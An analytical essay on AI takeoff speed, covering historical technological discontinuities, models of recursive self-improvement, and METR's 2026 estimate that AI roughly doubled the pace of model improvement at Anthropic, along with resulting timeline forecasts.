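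The essay frames this disagreement using the test described earlier, which counts takeoff as slow if a four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling. That test measures speed rather than continuity. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually and still be too small a part of the economy to matter until shortly before it takes over. A table in a reply to that post calculates total output by adding human output, held constant at 100, to AI output, which starts at 1.25.

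| Year | World output if AI output triples yearly | World output if AI output grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 101 |
| 1 | 104 | 113 |
| 2 | 111 | 225 |
| 3 | 134 | 1,350 |
| 4 | 201 | – |
| 5 | 404 | – |

If AI output triples each year, world output almost doubles between years 0 and 4, and any growth in human output completes the doubling. The first one-year doubling comes only after that, so takeoff is slow. If AI output grows tenfold each year, world output doubles within year 2, after rising only about 13% beforehand. Takeoff is then fast, even though AI output grows at a steady exponential rate.

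The boundary is roughly threefold growth a year, and the combined revenue of leading AI companies has recently grown at least that fast. Revenue is only a rough measure of output, and such growth may not last until AI's output is comparable to that of the rest of the economy. If it did, Christiano's prediction could fail this test even if he is right that every powerful system has a slightly weaker predecessor.

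### How often did past technologies jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, looked for jumps in 38 technological trends. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years ahead of schedule the record came. A hundred years' worth of progress in five years, for example, counts as a 95-year discontinuity. They called jumps of ten years or more "substantial" and those of a hundred or more "large".

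By this method, 20 trends had a substantial jump and 15 had a large one. The researchers judged only 20 of the 88 substantial jumps to be clear breaks with the past. The rest were not convincing, often because the earlier trend was noisy or short. Twelve trends had a jump that was both large and clear, and these jumps came from ten events. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the events and, less confidently, their causes.

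| Event | What jumped | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure, from 13 to 62.5 metres | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
| *Great Eastern* | Ship weight, about fivefold | One engineer's ambition |
| Two transatlantic telegraph cables (1858 and 1866) | Speed of short messages | A technology from land finally spanned the ocean |
| Paris Gun | Altitude, from about 1 to 25 miles | A weapon meant to frighten Parisians |
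| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Crossing speed, about fourfold | Aircraft reached the necessary range |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest span | A very busy crossing and a new theory of design |
| Nuclear weapons | Power per weight of explosive, from about 2 to 4,500 times that of TNT | New physics and enormous investment |
| Intercontinental missiles | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | Rockets reached the necessary range |
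| A ceramic superconductor (1987) | Highest working temperature, from about 30 to over 90 kelvin | An unexpected class of materials |

The first transatlantic flight, in 1919, shows how a threshold produces a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could already go about as fast as an ocean liner, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Aircraft then improved steadily for sixteen years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, they could make the crossing, and the record jumped to reflect all sixteen years of improvement. Anyone following the development of aircraft could have predicted the jump.

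The size of a jump also depends on the shape that researchers assume for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But those ships had been growing roughly hyperbolically, on a curve that reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The hyperbolic growth then stalled, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

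These results give some support to both sides of the AI debate. Thresholds and new physics did cause jumps, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. But jumps were concentrated in features that were not the main point of the technology, such as size. These features had 4.6 substantial jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else, which fits Christiano's claim that progress is smoother where people are trying hardest. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of ten years. Even AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012 and started the boom in deep learning, did not produce one.

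In the trends AI Impacts studied, large, clear jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, or about 1% in a decade, but they accounted for 14% of all progress. The 14% figure is more relevant to whether AI will reach a particular level in a jump, because AI may make a lot of progress in a few years. That figure is probably too high, since AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, which started from a list of 50 technologies, estimates that about four would have a large, clear jump, or 8%, compared with 32% in the AI Impacts sample. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts finds none of the arguments for a higher rate in AI convincing, but considers the question open.

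Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes of pace. The growth rate changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 superconductor and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace calls this link between jumps and changes of pace a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards than before.

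### Why the size of each step matters

Each of Hanson's thousands of insights would advance AI by a small step, while Yudkowsky's one missing insight would advance it by a large one. The random model of Li and colleagues shows the effect of step size. Suppose the logarithm of software quality initially grows at the same average rate in every case, equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months, but the size of the steps differs between cases. The other values come from Chan and colleagues' example, and all times are in months.

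| Size of each improvement | Average time to first doubling | Average time to infinity | Standard deviation of the time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 | 16.7 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 17.0 | 2.3 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 4.5 | 19.0 | 7.0 |
| 900% (tenfold) | 15.0 | 25.2 | 16.4 |

A tenfold step equals 3.3 doublings, so at the same average rate it takes 3.3 times as long as one doubling, or 15 months. Software quality doesn't change before then. Small steps bring the first doubling sooner because each one speeds up the next.

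Large steps also make the timing far less predictable. With tenfold steps, there is a 20% chance that software doesn't improve for two years and an 18% chance that it becomes ten times better within three months. With 1% steps, chance variations almost cancel out. But step size doesn't affect whether growth runs away, which depends only on whether r is above 1.

As the end approaches, the uncertainty about its timing stays proportional to the time left. When improvements are doublings, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and there is a 90% chance that the actual time left is between 2.1 and 7.1 times that doubling time. A government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants to be 95% sure of finishing in time would therefore have to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In the example, the doubling time starts at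 4.5 months, so the government couldn't be 95% sure of finishing in time even if it started immediately.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The new model scored about eight points higher on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gain that had previously taken about six months. By AI Impacts' method, this is a discontinuity of four months, far below a ten-year threshold. The more important question was whether the pace of progress had changed.

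Anthropic's estimates of how much progress sped up depended heavily on where it placed the break in the trend. With the break at Opus 4.5, progress sped up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the break at Opus 4.6, it sped up from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The second estimate covers only two months and depends almost entirely on one model.

A larger training run is one possible explanation. A leak described a new tier of models above Opus, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that training took about 10²⁷ calculations. That would be roughly on trend for the industry's largest training runs, but it could have been a big increase for Anthropic, and so have produced a one-time gain.

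Release decisions also affected what people saw. Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available, and the model it announced nine days later, Opus 4.7, was on the old trend. A customer who used only public models would therefore have noticed no jump. Announcement dates are also a poor guide to when a model was ready. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview four months later, it would have been exactly on trend.

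The choice of benchmarks could have exaggerated the gain, since Anthropic's index includes internal tests that the company may have worked harder to improve on. The model looked much less exceptional on Epoch AI's public scale, but Naam's conversion to that scale is also questionable. Naam used a Claude model to do it, and at least one older model's score doesn't match the published figure.

The remaining possibility is that research really had accelerated. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers, saying that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. It withheld the details, so outsiders can't check this. If the account is accurate, even a real acceleration in April was not evidence of a feedback loop.

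Later data favour the milder of Anthropic's two estimates. METR estimates that progress on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before. The more dramatic reading fits the later data poorly. Under the usual conversion from the index to METR's time horizon, the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview equalled almost three doublings, from 12 hours to about 87. Someone who concluded that the horizon would now double every month would have predicted more than 11,000 hours by November, or over five years of full-time work. METR's November update, which used a new set of tasks, estimated a horizon of about one working week.

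## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did in 2024 and most of 2025, and that AI is probably the main reason. This is the best estimate available, but METR would not be surprised if the models were really improving 1.3 or 3 times as fast. People outside Anthropic can't check most of the evidence behind the estimate. The published data also don't show whether the pace is still rising, so we can't tell from them whether this is a one-time gain or the start of runaway growth.

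### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made it. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis.

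The team used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

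At 1.9 times the old pace, one year brought roughly two years' worth of progress.

The 95% interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions about difficulty give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. To explain the 1.4, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

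If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, a return to its normal pace would also look like an acceleration.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would fit a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. Adding newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change of pace more plausible and a single step less so.

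METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later.

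AI was still mostly helping people. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that this might change.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be METR's most important finding about the future, but outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

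There are some reasons to trust it. METR kept control of its conclusions and disclosed where redactions affected them. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. However, METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

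In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two but described a higher figure as plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

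A twofold speedup matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra reports that in early November 2026 the company wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

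### Activity, output and pace

Most figures that AI companies publish measure either activity, such as how much code people produce, or output, meaning how well or how quickly AI completes particular work. These figures don't measure the pace of progress, because either can rise a great deal without making the next model arrive any sooner.

| Measure | Result | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Activity |
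| AI use by the median OpenAI researcher | $2,400 a day at list prices | Activity |
| Anthropic researchers' estimates of their own output, March 2026 | 4 times (median) | Perceived output |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed, October 2026 | 12 times (average) | Perceived output |
| Claude's speed-up of a small training program | From 3-fold to 52-fold in a year | Output |
| OpenAI agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours | From 23% to 46% in seven months | Output |
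| Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Pace |

The self-reports are the weakest evidence here. In March, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. Their median answer was 4x, though Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for never making clear what the number meant or how firmly it believed it. The October figure came from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji.

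People can be wrong about whether AI helps them. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly decided whether experienced software developers could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but METR (2026) reports that they took 19% longer with it, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. METR believes AI tools have since become more helpful. It tried to measure the change but got only very weak evidence, partly because lower pay affected who took part and because some developers ran several agents at once, which made their time hard to record.

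Tests with a fixed goal are more reliable but narrower. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The 52-fold gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

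Anthropic also tested models' judgment by asking them to suggest the next step at 129 points where a researcher had chosen badly. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. But at 127 other points, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. So humans still seem to contribute most of the judgment about which experiment to run.

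In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives success rates for agents that range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give to agents, so a change in the success rate can reflect a change in the tasks. Even a high success rate doesn't show how much sooner the research as a whole will finish.

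Mowshowitz reports that in September Anthropic estimated AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.5 or more. The estimate appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks. In April, the system card for Mythos Preview had described progress as "well short" of a doubling caused by AI.

### From eight times the code to less than twice the pace

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what eight times as much code would imply for research. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI arrived, and AI helps only with coding. In the simplest model,

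research output = √(code × other work)

If the amount of other work stays the same, eight times the code makes each researcher about 2.8 (√8) times as productive. The gain is less than eightfold because research also requires other work, which becomes scarcer relative to code.

The answer barely depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily code can replace other work. The next table shows, for different values of σ, what must have happened for code output to rise eightfold.

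| σ | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time away from coding. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding enormously faster, which also frees up time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time on it, so a smaller coding speed-up is enough. These effects almost cancel, so the overall research speed-up is similar in both cases. The assumptions rule out σ = 0, where code can't substitute for other work at all, because researchers would then have no use for more than twice as much code.

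The calculation depends much more on whether the new code is as useful as the old, since AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If AI-assisted code takes 1.83 times as many lines, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, researchers become 1.8 to 2.1 times as productive.

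People also write code that wouldn't have been worth writing by hand. Kwa's colleagues have built a web page for watching their agents and redone a project's entire statistical analysis to check one result. Some may write code with AI because it's fun. If the new code were 1.5 times as wordy and only half of it were useful, the real increase would be about 2.7-fold and researchers would be 1.6 times as productive. Kwa thinks a gain below twofold is unlikely and estimates about 2.5, but notes that others at METR disagree.

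Research speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because they still have to share the same chips. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research rises with researchers' productivity to the power 0.55. Under this formula, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make research 1.77 times as fast, and those who are 1.6 times as productive make it about 1.3 times as fast. So an eightfold rise in code is compatible with research going anywhere from 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as before. Doubling the pace would require researchers to become about 3.5 times as productive.

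Anthropic has already met one of these limits. Its engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

### When does an acceleration sustain itself?

AI can speed up AI research without creating a loop that keeps making itself faster. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues call such a loop *self-sustaining acceleration*. Two of them explain in a note for METR that the model splits the loop into effects, each of which can be estimated, and combines them to get the loop's overall strength.

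Better software raises research effort (φ), more effort speeds up progress (λ), and faster progress leads to better software until ideas become too hard to find (1/β). The acceleration sustains itself if the product of these three terms, λφ/β, is above 1.

Small errors in the links become large errors in the product. If φ = 0.8, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the product is 0.96, just below the threshold. If each link could be 20% too high or too low, the product could be anywhere from 0.49 to 1.66. The lower value would only double the steady growth rate, while the higher one would produce runaway growth.

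A doubled pace therefore doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold. The rough calibration described earlier puts its strength at only 0.6.

Cunningham and colleagues describe their calibration as very loose and intend it as a first draft. They are least sure how much an improvement in AI's abilities speeds up algorithmic progress. The acceleration could fade if data, experiments or computing power ran short, or if AI systems got better at research without getting better at much else. Cunningham and colleagues don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

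Their paper lists data that AI companies could release to narrow this down. One useful measurement would compare how much algorithmic progress the same team makes with an older model and with a newer one. Anthropic may already have similar evidence, since the material it asked METR to remove included Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress.

### One doubling or many?

Suppose the pace is now exactly twice what it was in 2024–25. Progress over the next two years then depends heavily on whether the pace stays constant, doubles every calendar year, or doubles with every two years' worth of progress. Anthropic made roughly two years' worth of progress in the year when its pace doubled. The table shows progress under each assumption, measured in years at the old pace.

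| Months from now | Pace stays doubled | Pace doubles every year | Pace doubles with every two years' worth of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 18 | 3.0 | 5.3 | infinite since month 17 |
| 24 | 4.0 | 8.7 | – |

With a one-time doubling of the pace, two years bring four years' worth of progress at the original pace, and growth stays exponential. If the pace then keeps doubling every year, two years bring almost nine years' worth, and the pace ends at eight times the original. Growth is then super-exponential but always finite.

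The last column shows hyperbolic growth, in which the pace doubles in about 8.7 months, then in another 4.3, then in another 2.2. Real constraints would stop this growth before month 17, but even if it stopped in month 15, it would have brought almost six years' worth of progress.

A weaker loop would fall between the first two columns. If the pace rose from 2 to 2.5 and then levelled off, two years would bring between four and five years' worth of progress.

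### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment led several forecasters to expect advanced AI much sooner. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, argues that doubling the pace of research implies a far larger gain for individual researchers. This reverses the direction of Kwa's reasoning, which went from code to the pace of research.

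The first step is to separate software from training compute. Suppose each provided half of the old progress. If total progress doubles and training compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply 1.5 times the old total, up from 0.5, so it must improve three times as fast. If software had provided two-thirds of the old progress, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because it is uncertain how large the speed-up is and how much of it AI caused.

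If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour productivity. Researchers then have to be four to nine times as productive for software progress to be two to three times as fast. Cotra raises the productivity figure to perhaps ten, because months of faster progress have also used up easy ideas faster. This is as if each researcher had ten days to work in every day, rather than as if there were ten times as many researchers.

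Ten is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but to square with Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 for the spring, researchers' gains would have had to quadruple in about half a year. Newer models could explain part of the difference, and so could AI's help with work other than coding, which Kwa left out. Or AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

Cotra then considers what happens if the gains compound, and concludes that a "naive" extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra is right to call it naive, because it requires more than METR's result. Each improvement in AI must keep raising researchers' productivity by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and neither computing power nor human judgment can become a serious bottleneck. This scenario resembles the last column of the table.

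The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", also shortened its forecasts. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development substantially. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their forecast depends mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. They also assume that the speed-up on tasks with clear answers will extend to the rest of an AI researcher's work.

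Benjamin Todd reached similar dates from a different trend. According to Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on how much AI research is automated and found that Claude would lead research at the company by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than those AI has already taken over. If setting research direction is a different kind of task, the trend would flatten near the end.

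### How strong is the case for compounding?

Recent forecasting errors are a reason not to dismiss these forecasts. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's main estimate. Forecasters who expected little acceleration have had to change their minds, while Mowshowitz had expected acceleration like this.

But one acceleration doesn't show that more will follow. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new method can speed up progress without any feedback loop. METR attributes acceleration in a later period to AI, but most of the evidence for this isn't public.

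The public time horizon still doubles about every 110 days, much as it did during 2025, so it also shows no sign that progress has recently become twice as fast. This makes the 1.9 figure seem less likely to hold for AI progress in general, but it doesn't refute METR's assessment, because the horizon comes from a new set of tasks and leaves out unreleased models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes differences between the newest models harder to measure.

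More data will settle the question only slowly. After six months, a one-time doubling and the two compounding cases differ by about a fifth of a year's worth of progress. After twelve months, the average pace would be twice the old one in the first case, 2.9 times in the second and 3.4 times in the third. METR's interval for the past year runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so another year of equally noisy data might barely separate a steady pace from one that doubles every year. In the third case, the curve would reach infinity about five months after that year ended.
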